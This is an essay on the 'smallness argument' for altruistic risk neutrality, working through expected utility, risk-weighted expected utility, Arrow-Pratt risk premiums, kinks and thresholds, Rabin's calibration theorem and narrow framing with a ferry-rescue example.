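# The smallness argument for altruistic risk neutrality, and why it fails for bets on civilization

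## What it means to be cautious about doing good

Altruistic risk neutrality is the view that someone trying to do good should pick whichever option does the most good on average, however widely its possible results vary. The standard theory of rational choice does not require this, and some philosophers think a good deal more caution is reasonable. The smallness argument is that one person changes the world very little, so even someone who is cautious about how the world as a whole turns out has almost no reason to be cautious in their own choices. This leads to nearly the same advice as risk neutrality. Whether the argument is right depends on what exactly the person is cautious about.

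A ferry is sinking with 21 people aboard, and the only rescue crew on duty can take either a lifeboat or a helicopter. The lifeboat is certain to save ten people. The helicopter has a 50% chance of saving all 21 and a 50% chance of turning back in bad weather and saving nobody.

An outcome is a complete way things might turn out. Its total value is how good the whole world would be, including the parts the crew cannot affect. For now, suppose that the passengers are all there is to count and that each life saved adds one unit. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible total values, each multiplied by its probability. This is 10 for the lifeboat and 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × 0 = 10.5 for the helicopter. Risk neutrality means ranking options by expected value alone, so a risk-neutral altruist sends the helicopter.

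Many people would hesitate. Psychologists have long studied a similar case, the disease problem, in which an outbreak threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain; the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the original experiment, 72% chose the certain programme. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed the answers of 88,181 people in 47 countries and found that wording made a large difference. In the survey's published data, the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, 66.2% chose the certain programme when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and 36.5% when they were described in terms of deaths. A fixed valuation of the number of survivors can't explain that difference, because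 the outcomes are the same under both wordings. The certain programme also saves as many people on average as the gamble (a third of 600 is 200), whereas the lifeboat gives up half a life on average.

Real donors lean towards certainty too, but their reasons are unclear. In *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) let a representative British sample give away small sums. Of those who gave, 84.7% picked a charity with reliable results, such as one distributing bed nets, over one working against a rare catastrophe, such as nuclear war. But the participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, and donors tended to think that the kind of charity they picked had more impact. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2015) found that people treated risk to a charity much like risk to themselves until giving cost them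 money, and then used the risk as an excuse to keep it. Donors' preference for certainty is therefore poor evidence that they hold a considered, cautious view about total value.

### A valuation that bends

Decision theorists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, a rule u that gives each level of total value V a number. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

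EU = p₁u(V₁) + p₂u(V₂) + … + pₙu(Vₙ)

If u is a straight line, expected utility ranks options exactly as expected value does. If u is concave, each further unit of total value still adds utility, but less than the one before. Take u(V) = √V. The lifeboat scores √10 ≈ 3.16 and the helicopter 0.5 × √21 ≈ 2.29, so the lifeboat wins. An altruist with this valuation would send the helicopter only if its chance of success were at least about 69%.

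Such an altruist need not think that the 21st passenger matters less than the first. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) imagines an agent who cares only about saving lives, always prefers saving more, and values every life equally. The standard axioms of expected utility theory still allow this agent to maximize the expectation of any increasing function of lives saved, however sharply it curves. They therefore don't require the agent to prefer an even chance of saving ten people to saving one for certain, or even a 50% chance of saving 1,000 to a 51% chance of saving ten. Tarsney thinks that some part of ethics should require these preferences, even if decision theory does not. Similarly, a utilitarian who accepts expected utility theory may use any increasing function of total welfare as the utility function, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making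 Under Uncertainty*.

### Money is not total value

Much writing on altruism and risk confuses caution about doing good with the diminishing returns of money. Tomasik (2013), in the essay *When should altruists be financially risk averse* on the website Reducing Suffering, says that private individuals avoid financial gambles because securing basic needs matters more than a long shot at a second mansion. Tomasik argues that charity is different because sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one. Donors to large charities that can absorb more money should therefore be roughly risk-neutral, but donors to small start-up charities should not, partly because returns to money fall off quickly there.

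The shape of the curve relating total value to utility represents an attitude to risk. This curve is separate from the one relating money to good done, whose shape is a fact about charities. Although sparing ten animals is ten times as good as sparing one, it doesn't follow that a one-in-ten chance of sparing ten is as good as sparing one for certain.

The curves can also differ in the other direction. A commenter on the essay *Against much financial risk tolerance* cites an estimate by the funder Open Philanthropy that, for one group of highly rated charities, each 10% rise in annual spending lowers the good done by the next dollar by about 3.8%. If that rate held at every level of spending, doubling the budget would do only about 1.54 times as much good. A funder who supplied the whole budget and was risk-neutral about lives would then refuse to stake it on a fair double-or-nothing bet.

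The glossary Effective Altruism Concepts distinguishes the economist's risk aversion, which comes from diminishing returns to money, from a "pure" aversion to spread in whatever the agent values. It concludes that because returns to altruistic effort diminish slowly, altruists should perhaps be roughly risk-neutral overall, unless the philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative to expected utility theory is correct. But this leaves out the possibility that an altruist could follow expected utility theory, face no diminishing returns to money, and still have a concave valuation of total value.

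Many donors first consider their smallness when thinking about money. Paul Christiano's 2013 essay *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* opens with the idea that "my own investment is minuscule compared to an entire world full of philanthropists", so the value of one investor's returns is roughly linear. Christiano then rejects this reasoning because investors tend to gain and lose money together. When one altruist's portfolio shrinks, other donors have usually lost money too, so each remaining dollar matters more. The same concern arises for an argument about total value.

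### Extra weight on the worse outcomes

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, puts the caution into the weights and can leave u as straight as one likes. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, ranks an option's outcomes from the worst, V₁, to the best, Vₙ. The option guarantees at least V₁, and beyond that it offers a series of steps up. Expected utility counts each step at the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak puts that probability through a risk function r first:

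REU = u(V₁) + r(P₂)[u(V₂) − u(V₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(Vₙ) − u(Vₙ₋₁)]

Here Pᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as Vᵢ. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², a step keeps most of its weight if the agent will probably reach it, and loses nearly all of it if reaching it is improbable.

Buchak's example is a choice of job. A dull, stable post has utility 4. A start-up has utility 1 if it fails (probability 0.2), 4 if it does moderately well (0.5), 6 if it does very well (0.29) and 7 if it is a sensation (0.01). Expected utility favours the start-up by a hair, 4.01 to 4. With r(p) = p² the start-up is worth

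1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 ≈ 3.10

and the stable post wins comfortably. On the ferry, with u equal to lives saved, the same r makes the helicopter worth 0.5² × 21 = 5.25 against the lifeboat's 10.

The square-root valuation also makes the helicopter equivalent to 5.25 certain rescues, so we can't distinguish the two kinds of caution from the ferry case alone. If we add 100 people who are safe on shore whatever the crew does, the lifeboat leads to a total of 110 and the helicopter to 100 or 121. The square-root valuation gives the lifeboat √110 ≈ 10.49 and the helicopter 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 11 = 10.5, so it now ranks the helicopter higher. The risk-weighted valuation gives 110 and 105.25, the same gap as before. Even a billion people on shore wouldn't change that gap, because r discounts only the steps between outcomes, which stay the same. Uncertainty about how many people are on shore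 could change it, which is why background uncertainty (uncertainty about the part of total value that does not depend on the agent's choice) matters so much to the argument.

### What cautious and bold agents agree on

Philosophers dispute whether either kind of caution is defensible when other people's lives are at stake. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that it is not, and that we should maximize expected welfare when our choices affect others. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer a consistent policy of maximizing expected value. But Tarsney reports a general consensus that the standard long-run arguments fail, partly because nobody faces an endless series of independent gambles.

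A different argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who derived a form of utilitarianism from expected utility theory, impartiality and one further principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this principle as saying, roughly, that an agent ought to choose an option that is better for each person separately, given the uncertainty. Suppose nobody can tell which ten passengers the lifeboat would reach. Each of the 21 then has a 48% chance of rescue by lifeboat and a 50% chance by helicopter, so all of them have reason to want the helicopter, and a crew that sends the lifeboat overrides them all. That seems a serious objection to caution. But once the ten people nearest the lifeboat know who they are, they have reason to prefer it. Even if nobody knows, a defender of caution may hold that a disaster in which everyone dies is worse than the passengers' separate odds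 suggest.

The smallness argument is attractive partly because it doesn't require settling this dispute. It can also use a rule that nearly all parties accept, stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets on one toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails, and each pays nothing otherwise.

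| | Chance of at least $0 | Chance of at least $1 | Chance of at least $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tails ticket | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Tails ticket dominates, even though the Heads ticket brings a better prize if the coin lands heads. For any prize the Heads ticket might bring, the Tails ticket is at least as likely to bring one at least that good, so it is hard to see what could justify taking the Heads ticket. Expected utility respects dominance whenever u increases with total value. Buchak's rule does too if r is strictly increasing. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that this is because every outcome then has positive weight in the sum. On the ferry, neither option dominates. The lifeboat has the better chance of saving at least ten people and the helicopter the better chance of saving at least eleven, so the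 crew can be cautious without violating dominance.

### The argument and its premises

The smallness argument is that caution about total value matters when a choice could change the total a lot, but nothing one altruist does will change it by more than a tiny fraction. The conclusion is that one altruist should rank options almost exactly by expected value, even if they are cautious about the total.

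It needs four premises:

1. The agent cares about total value. Someone who is cautious about the good they do themselves can go on preferring the lifeboat however many people are on shore.
2. The agent's effect is small, relative to total value, in every outcome, including the very improbable ones.
3. The effect is independent of the rest of the world, so that whether the agent's bet pays off is statistically unrelated to how everything else turns out.
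4. The valuation has no kink at the relevant point. A kink is a sharp corner, and a corner does not straighten out as the stakes shrink. Buchak's valuation has one wherever the rest of total value is certain: divide every number on the ferry by a thousand, and the lifeboat still beats the helicopter by 10 to 5.25.

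## Why small stakes make a concave valuation nearly linear

In the ferry example, the lifeboat was the better choice under the square-root valuation until the total included 100 people on shore, and then the helicopter was better. The choice changed because the square-root curve bends much less between 100 and 121 than between 0 and 21, not because the crew became bolder.

Calculus gives the amount of caution that remains. Let W be total value if the altruist adds nothing, and let x be the amount the altruist adds. For now, suppose the altruist knows W. If u is smooth, then for small x

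u(W + x) ≈ u(W) + u′(W)x + ½u″(W)x²

Here u′(W) is the slope of the curve at W, and u″(W) is the rate at which the slope changes, which is negative for a concave valuation. This is a Taylor expansion, and the terms it leaves out shrink even faster than x² does. When x is uncertain, averaging over its possible values gives

EU ≈ u(W) + u′(W)E[x] + ½u″(W)E[x²]

where E[x] is the expected gain. The term u(W) is the same for every option. The slope term is proportional to the expected gain, so on its own it would rank options exactly as risk neutrality does. All the caution is in the squared term. If we divide every stake by a thousand, the slope term falls to a thousandth of its size and the squared term to a millionth. For small enough stakes, the option with the higher expected gain therefore wins. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, credits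 the economist Kenneth Arrow with a general form of this result: someone who maximizes expected utility, and whose utility function has a slope everywhere, will always want a sufficiently small stake in a bet with a positive expected value.

Economists usually express the remaining caution as a risk premium π, the amount of expected gain the agent would give up to be rid of the risk. It solves u(W + E[x] − π) = E[u(W + x)]. Expanding both sides gives

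π ≈ ½ × A(W) × Var(x), where A(W) = −u″(W)/u′(W)

Var(x) is the variance of the gain, and A(W) is the agent's absolute risk aversion. We divide u″ by the slope of u because multiplying u by ten makes u″ ten times as large without changing any choice. The statistician John Pratt published this formula, known as the Arrow-Pratt premium, in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* in 1964. The paper deals with utility functions for money, but the algebra also works for total value.

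### One unit in a billion

Suppose total value is one billion units and the altruist's valuation is logarithmic, u(V) = ln V, so a 1% rise in total value always counts the same. The altruist can add 1 unit for certain or take an even chance of adding 2.1 units or nothing. The gamble adds 1.05 units on average, 0.05 more than the certain option.

For the logarithm, A(W) is 1/W, or 10⁻⁹. The variance of the gamble is 1.05² = 1.1025, so the premium is

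½ × 10⁻⁹ × 1.1025 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ units

The expected advantage is about 90 million times as large, so the cautious altruist gambles. A risk-neutral altruist would give up the sure unit for a prize of more than 2 units, and the cautious altruist would need more than 2.000000001.

A more cautious valuation makes little difference. Economists measure curvature by relative risk aversion, which is A(W) multiplied by W and equals 1 for the logarithm. If relative risk aversion is 10, the premium is only about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ units. To prefer the sure unit, the altruist would need a relative risk aversion of about 90 million, and each further unit would then count for roughly 9% less than the one before. Rabin's calibration theorem shows that such a steep curve implies absurd choices over larger stakes.

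The result depends on the size of the stakes. If both options grow together, the expected advantage grows in proportion, while the premium grows roughly with the square:

| Sure gain (units) | Prize in the gamble | Expected advantage of the gamble | Risk premium | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.05 | 0.00000000055 | Gamble |
| 1 million | 2.1 million | 50,000 | 551 | Gamble |
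| 10 million | 21 million | 500,000 | 54,600 | Gamble |
| 100 million | 210 million | 5 million | 5 million | Either |
| 200 million | 420 million | 10 million | 18.4 million | Sure gain |

To find the crossing point exactly, write the sure gain as a share s of total value. The altruist is indifferent when ln(1 + s) = ½ ln(1 + 2.1s), which is the same as

(1 + s)² = 1 + 2.1s

and the solution is s = 0.1. Above one tenth of total value, the altruist takes the sure gain.

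Whether an effect is small enough to ignore caution depends on how much better the gamble is on average and on the degree of risk aversion, so one tenth is not a general boundary. With a prize of 2.01 times the sure gain, the preferred option would change at one hundredth of total value. With the original prize and a relative risk aversion of 2, it would change at about one twenty-first.

### Small compared with what?

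Altruists first applied the argument to careers and investments. In *Salary or startup?*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in January 2012, Carl Shulman imagined Sam, a Google engineer tempted to start a company. In the data Shulman used on American start-ups with venture capital, founding teams made $9.2 million on average from their shares, but about two-thirds made less than $1 million. For someone with logarithmic utility who wants the money only for personal spending, that prospect is worth only as much as a guaranteed $2.0 million. But Sam also gives to charity. Shulman argued that Sam can often treat a sure donation of $1,000 as no better than a one-in-ten chance of donating $10,000, so long as the donations don't become huge relative to the cause. Sam could therefore promise to give away half of any proceeds above $10 million and, unlike a purely self-interested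 engineer, would have those possible donations as a reason to take the risk.

A more recent paper, *Counterfactual Giving*, quantifies the comparison. Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023. A median lawyer who donated a whole year's salary of $145,760 would have increased that total by less than one part in three million. For a typical donor, then, giving twice as much should do about twice as much good.

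Christiano's "knee-jerk" first thought in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, which he went on to reject, has the same form. Later in 2013, Tomasik thought that extra donations of up to a few hundred thousand dollars would have roughly linear expected value for Vegan Outreach, a charity with a budget of about $1 million. But he guessed that $1 billion would be at most 300 to 500 times as valuable as $1 million. On that guess, even an altruist who is risk-neutral about doing good should prefer a sure $1 million to a one-in-600 chance of $1 billion, although the gamble pays about $1.7 million on average.

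Shulman, Christiano and Tomasik all discuss money given to a cause. Their conclusion follows from applying the same expansion to the curve that relates a cause's funding to the good it does, and it holds only if the donor provides a small share of that funding. In the billion-unit example, which concerns total value, x is the good the money does after any diminishing returns, and it must be small relative to everything of value in the world.

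This condition is much easier to meet. A small charity's only funder supplies its whole budget, and may have good reason to avoid financial gambles. But the charity's whole output is a tiny part of total value, so once the funder has allowed for diminishing returns to money, a concave valuation of total value adds almost no further reason for caution.

### Thresholds and kinks

Both versions need a smooth curve, and real causes don't always have one. Tomasik gives the example of a charity that prevents one unit of suffering per dollar up to a budget of $100 million, and 0.9 units per dollar after that. Suppose the budget is exactly $100 million, including a planned gift, and the donor stakes part of that gift on a fair coin. With a $1,000 bet, winning prevents another 900 units of suffering and losing prevents 1,000 fewer, so the bet prevents 50 fewer units on average. With a $10 bet, the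 expected loss is half a unit. It is 0.05 units per dollar staked, however small the bet.

A kink in the valuation curve can produce what economists call first-order risk aversion. Segal and Spivak (1996), in *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability*, define it as a risk premium proportional to the stake when the stake is small. A smooth curve gives second-order risk aversion, where the premium shrinks with the square of the stake. Machina (2000), in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, lists ordinary sources of kinks in people's attitudes to money, including tax brackets, the option of bankruptcy and the wish to buy something large and indivisible.

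An altruist's valuation of total value could have a kink too. Someone might regard a certain level as good enough and count every unit above it for less. In the billion-unit example, put the corner at the level the world reaches with the sure unit, and let each unit beyond it count for 0.9. The sure option is then worth 1 and the gamble is worth

½ × (1 + 1.1 × 0.9) = 0.995

The altruist takes the sure unit, even though the stakes are about a billionth of the total.

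This objection requires the altruist to know where the corner is. According to Machina, a result by Safra and Segal implies that risk-averse expected utility maximizers have only second-order risk aversion at almost every level of wealth. Kinks are exceptional points on the curve, and the corner matters only if it falls between the bet's worst and best results. Suppose total value without the altruist is equally likely to be anywhere within 500 units of the corner, and the bet's outcome is independent of that value. The corner then has very little chance of falling inside the bet's range, which is 2.1 units wide. Averaged over the possibilities, gambling is better than declining by about 0.047, so the altruist again takes the gamble.

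Uncertainty has the same effect for Tomasik's charity. If its budget is equally likely to be anywhere between $90 million and $110 million, the $1,000 bet lowers expected value by 0.0025 units instead of 50. Doubling the stake quadruples this loss, so the premium is again proportional to the square of the stake.

This reply fails if the kink moves with the agent. In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), the kink sits at the reference point from which the agent measures gains and losses, and it dominates the agent's attitude to small gambles. If the reference point is how the world would have been without the altruist, uncertainty about the level of total value makes no difference. But such an altruist values changes rather than the total, which contradicts the argument's first premise. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) also shows that, with plausible amounts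 of background risk, no theory can imply aversion to small gambles, respect stochastic dominance and take the background risk into account. Keeping the kink therefore means giving up one of the other two conditions.

A threshold is more abrupt than a kink. Suppose a charity will close unless it raises another $50,000, and it has only one donor left to ask. If the donor has exactly $50,000, a fair double-or-nothing bet cuts the charity's chance of survival from certainty to one half. If the donor has $25,000, the same bet raises that chance from zero to one half. A threshold in a known place can therefore justify boldness as well as caution. Early money can decide whether a start-up charity gets established, which is another reason Tomasik gives for caution there. But Tomasik thinks caution matters less when there are many potential funders, since at least one or two will probably do well.

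Often nobody knows where the threshold is. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, models a problem as completely solved once spending reaches a critical amount D. Suppose D lies between $1 million and about $1 billion, and each of the ten doublings in that range is equally likely to contain it. Each doubling of spending then adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. Once spending has reached $100 million, the next $1,000 adds about 1.4 in a million to the chance as judged at the outset, and spending $2,000 instead adds about twice that. Cotton-Barratt argues that expected benefits should often rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, which is a smooth curve. Environmental tipping points behave similarly. Pannell Discussions, a blog that covers natural resource management, illustrates how the probability of a bad outcome climbs steadily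 when a threshold is sharp but its location is uncertain.

Uncertainty makes the expected return to a small gift roughly proportional to its size, but the rate of return may still be high or low. In McBride's (2003) model of contributions to a public good that needs a minimum level of funding, more uncertainty about that minimum makes each contributor more likely to be decisive if the good is valuable enough, and less likely otherwise.

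Smoothly raising the chance of crossing a threshold also doesn't change how much is gained by crossing it. The extra $1,000 will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it might solve the whole problem. With a logarithmic valuation and total value W, a small chance of gaining G units carries a risk premium of about G/(2W) of the expected gain, as long as G is well below W. For a charity whose survival is worth 1,000 units in a world worth a billion, the premium is half a millionth of the expected gain, which the altruist can ignore. For a tipping point worth a tenth of total value, the premium is about 5%, the same share at which the altruist became indifferent in the original gamble.

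## Rabin's calibration theorem

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem about bets with money. If a concave utility function leads someone to turn down a slightly favourable small bet from every starting level of wealth in a wide range, the same function leads them to turn down enormously favourable large bets. How small the stakes must be before a concave valuation is nearly linear depends on the curve, but the theorem all but rules out defending caution with a curve that bends enough to favour the lifeboat over the helicopter without strange consequences elsewhere.

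The theorem assumes only that utility rises with wealth and that the curve is concave. The curve doesn't have to follow a particular formula, and it can even have corners, since a single corner can't explain refusals across a wide range of wealth.

### How the refusals compound

Take an even chance of losing 100 units or gaining 110, and let w be the starting level. Refusing the bet means that

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

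The 110 units above w are together worth no more than the 100 units below it. On average, then, a unit above w is worth at most 10/11 of a unit below. Because u is concave, the slope at w + 110 is no steeper than the average slope above w, and the slope at w − 100 is no gentler than the average below. So

u′(w + 110) ≤ (10/11) × u′(w − 100)

Marginal utility, the worth of one more unit, falls by at least one eleventh over these 210 units. If the person also refuses the bet from a starting level 210 units higher, it falls by another eleventh over the next 210. A range of 21,000 units contains a hundred such steps, and (10/11)¹⁰⁰ is about 7 × 10⁻⁵. A unit at the top of the range is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a unit at the bottom. Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, give the general formula for someone who refuses to risk l for an equal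 chance of g at every level from a to b:

u′(b) < u′(a) × (l/g)^((b − a)/(l + g))

This compounding limits what any prize can be worth. Let a unit at w be worth 1. The first 210 units above w are worth at most 210, the next 210 at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 210 × 11 = 2,310, so no gain can be worth more than that. Losing 2,310 units means losing at least 2,310 in value, since every unit below w is worth at least 1. Someone who refuses the small bet at every level must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 2,310 units or gaining any amount, however large.

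We can lower that number by counting in steps of 110. In *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited*, Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2022) give a simpler version of the theorem. Let r be the utility of the first g units gained above w. If the person refuses the small bet throughout the range, then for whole numbers m and k

u(w + mg) − u(w) ≤ r × [1 − (l/g)ᵐ] / [1 − l/g]

u(w) − u(w − kg) ≥ r × [(g/l)ᵏ − 1] / [1 − l/g]

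Rabin's original theorem puts looser bounds on the same two quantities. The first line is an upper bound on the value of winning m blocks of g units. For the 100-or-110 bet, it never exceeds 11r, however large m is. The second line is a lower bound on how much losing k blocks reduces value, and it grows exponentially with k. Losing eight blocks, or 880 units, reduces value by at least about 12.6r, so no prize can compensate for an even chance of losing them. Rabin's table lists the loss that no prize can offset as 1,000 units.

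### Twelve million dollars

Refusing a bet at every level of wealth is a strong condition, so Rabin also worked out cases where the refusal holds only over a limited range of wealth. In the best-known one, a person rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at all wealth levels below $300,000. Above that level, Rabin assumes only that the utility curve doesn't start bending upwards. With wealth of $290,000, this person must reject an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

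Balter and colleagues raise the prize to about $23.5 million, and their formulas show why it is so large. Losing $2,000 lowers utility by at least 51r, where r is now the utility of the first $110 gained. The $9,900 just above $290,000 adds at most 11r. After that, each $110 may add less than a five-thousandth of r, so making up the remaining 40r can take more than 200,000 such blocks.

The prize depends heavily on how good the rejected small bet was. For someone at $290,000 who rejects the small bet at all wealth levels up to $300,000, Balter and colleagues calculate that the following even bets are also unacceptable:

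| Small bet rejected | Prize refused when $2,000 is at risk | Prize refused when $10,000 is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lose $100 or gain $101 | $2,491 | $38,730 |
| Lose $100 or gain $105 | $133,200 | $23.2 million |
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | $23.5 million | $37.0 billion |
| Lose $100 or gain $125 | $1.2 trillion | $2 quintillion |

The refusal in the top row is fairly plausible, since many sensible people would decline to risk $2,000 for an equal chance of gaining $2,491. The theorem is a serious problem for people who turn down clearly favourable bets, such as an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110.

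### The same bet in lives

Compared with the lifeboat, which is certain to save ten people, the helicopter offers an even chance of losing 10 lives or gaining 11. This is Rabin's bet with the stakes divided by ten. Suppose the crew justify choosing the lifeboat by a concave valuation of the total number of people alive, and would choose it whatever that total was. Then they must reject any bet with an even chance of losing 88 lives, however many lives they could gain. For example, they must save 88 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving everyone on Earth or nobody.

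It doesn't help the crew much to say that they prefer the lifeboat only at totals close to the actual one. If they would choose it at every total from today's up to 4,000 more, Balter and colleagues' figures imply that they must refuse an even chance of losing 122 lives or saving a million. The world's population grows by more than 4,000 in an hour, so to escape this conclusion the crew would have to stop choosing the lifeboat within the hour.

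*Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson 2021) applies Rabin's argument to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Suppose Ann will live nine-tenths of a year less than Bob, and we can either close the gap or give Bob another year. Closing the gap seems reasonable. But if a prioritarian would do this however well off the two were, she must also close an eight-year gap rather than give Bob any number of extra years. The arithmetic is the same as for the cautious altruist, although the prioritarian's curve applies to each person's well-being rather than to the total. Nebel and Stefánsson find every way of avoiding this result unpalatable. One is to give up the aversion to small inequalities, which corresponds to sending the helicopter.

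An altruist who finds these large refusals absurd can't use a concave valuation of the total to explain noticeable caution over a few lives. Another explanation might still work, such as a risk-weighted valuation, which the original theorem does not cover.

The theorem gives no reason to think that caution over large stakes is irrational. Rabin thinks diminishing marginal utility probably explains much of people's aversion to large financial risks. An altruist with a logarithmic valuation rejects the 10-or-11 bet only if the total is below 110, and so sends the helicopter in any realistic case. The same altruist refuses an even chance of halving total value or raising it by 90%, although that gamble adds 20% on average. The theorem also doesn't show that the true valuation is linear, because it is compatible with a logarithmic valuation, under which an altruist accepts the small bet at nearly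 every total.

### Is the starting assumption fair?

Rabin was mainly arguing about how people behave. If they refuse small favourable bets and accept large ones, the curvature of a utility function for wealth can't be the reason. Some critics object to the assumption that anyone would refuse the small bet over such a wide range of wealth. In *Rabin on Expected Utility and Small Risks* (2004), the economist Eric Rasmusen considers an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. He thinks it would be strange for someone with $1 million to refuse, since they are choosing between $1,000,000 for certain and an even chance of $999,990 or $1,000,011. He grants that a poor person with only $10 for the day's food might refuse the same bet.

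Safra and Segal answer a similar objection from Palacios-Huerta and Serrano by narrowing the range of wealth over which the small bet is rejected. Someone who rejects the bet to lose $100 or gain $110 throughout a $20,000 range must, at the lowest wealth in that range, refuse to pay four cents for a 1-in-100,000 chance of $10 million. If the range is $30,000, they must, at the highest wealth in it, refuse a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 1,699/1,700 and otherwise loses $30,000.

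The smallness argument hardly depends on who is right about this. If reasonable people with concave utility functions would accept the small bet, as the critics think, then they are nearly risk-neutral over small stakes, which is the argument's conclusion about altruists.

People do refuse such bets, including very wealthy people. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* cites a finding by Barberis, Huang and Thaler (2006) that 71% of a group of US bank clients, with median wealth above $10 million, rejected a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550. In *Individual Preferences, Monetary Gambles, and Stock Market Participation*, they used this evidence to argue that many standard theories of choice are missing something. Most MBA students and financial advisers rejected the bet too, according to Kőszegi and Rabin in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*. Kőszegi and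 Rabin calculate that someone with $1 million in lifetime wealth and constant relative risk aversion who rejects this bet must also reject an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $100 trillion.

The bank clients had no money at stake, so their answers may not match what they would do with real money. But it's hard to believe that a $500 loss would noticeably change the value of a dollar to someone with $10 million.

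Rasmusen suggests that people often avoid small risks to save themselves trouble, or because they suspect that the other side knows more. In one example, telephone customers paid 45 cents a month to insure against wiring repairs that would cost them 28 cents a month on average. They may have wanted to avoid thinking about repairs, or feared that the company knew repairs were common. Such explanations are plausible for telephone wiring, but less so for a survey question that states the odds. They could also apply to a donor who avoids a speculative charity because they distrust its estimates. This donor may look cautious about total value, but actually disagree with the charity about the expected value.

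*Calibrating the Subjective* (Whitmeyer 2025) shows formally that this kind of uncertainty about beliefs limits Rabin's argument. If we see someone reject a bet but don't know what chance of winning they assigned it, we can infer only that they would reject bets with at least as large a loss and no better ratio of gain to loss. Rabin's extreme implications no longer follow, because the person might be pessimistic about the odds rather than risk-averse. Even a risk-neutral crew would keep the helicopter on the ground if they put its chance of success below 10/21, or about 48%.

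Whitmeyer's result matters to anyone inferring altruists' valuations from their choices, since few charitable projects come with agreed odds. It also allows the value of money to depend on whether the bet succeeds. But a crew who accept that the chance is one half, and who value each total the same whether or not the helicopter gets through, are still in Rabin's original case.

### Final totals or gains and losses

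Another dispute is about what the utility function measures. Gu, Walker and Yoo (2025) point out in *Narrow Framing in Risk Aversion Experiments* that the axioms of expected utility theory allow the function to apply either to final wealth or to the prizes themselves. They credit Cox and Sadiraj, and separately Rubinstein, with observing that Rabin's criticism doesn't apply if the function measures gains and losses. Each new bet then starts from zero on the same curve, so refusing it at many levels of wealth reveals no more about the curve than refusing it once.

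This defence works well for the bank clients but poorly for an altruist who cares about total value. The crew's justification was a curve over the total number of people alive, so a different total puts them at a different place on the curve.

Giving up expected utility theory doesn't always avoid the problem either, because Safra and Segal derive similar results for several alternatives. Their results apply to theories that behave like expected utility with a smooth utility curve when a gamble changes slightly, provided that risk aversion varies in a regular way from one gamble to another.

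Theories in which a kink moves with the agent's wealth can avoid Rabin's conclusion. In one of Safra and Segal's examples, the agent counts each dollar above a gamble's overall value half as much as each dollar below it. At every level of wealth, this agent refuses to risk $100 for an equal chance of winning less than $200, but accepts an even-chance bet of any size if the prize is more than twice the possible loss. This attitude is demanding, but it doesn't become more extreme as the stakes grow.

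### Narrow framing

The usual explanation for people's caution over small bets is narrow framing, which means evaluating a gamble separately from one's other wealth and risks. The economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200 but was willing to take a hundred such bets together. The hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and have only a 1-in-2,300 chance of losing any money, so Rabin considers it unreasonable to refuse them. But expected utility theory implies that someone who would refuse the single bet at every wealth level in a wide enough range should also refuse the hundred.

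Samuelson thought the mistake was accepting the hundred bets. Rabin instead finds that diminishing marginal utility can't explain refusing the single bet, because anyone who consistently refused it for that reason would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $200 or gaining $20,000. Someone who considers each offer separately and dislikes losses more than they like equal gains could easily refuse the single bet and accept the hundred.

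Gu and colleagues tested for narrow framing directly, using three lottery experiments with Dutch participants whose finances they could estimate from surveys. Their model adds a fraction ω of a person's wealth to each prize before applying the utility function. The fraction ranges from 0, for people who consider only the lottery, to 1, for people who consider all their wealth. In all three experiments, they estimated that participants considered less than €1 of every €1,000 of wealth. When they used monthly income instead, the highest estimate was €7 of every €1,000. Andersen and colleagues had earlier found that Danish adults also took almost none of their wealth into account.

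Narrow framing could also explain why the lifeboat is so appealing. The crew think about the 21 people on the ferry. The billions elsewhere seem irrelevant to the decision, although their number matters if value is concave in the total.

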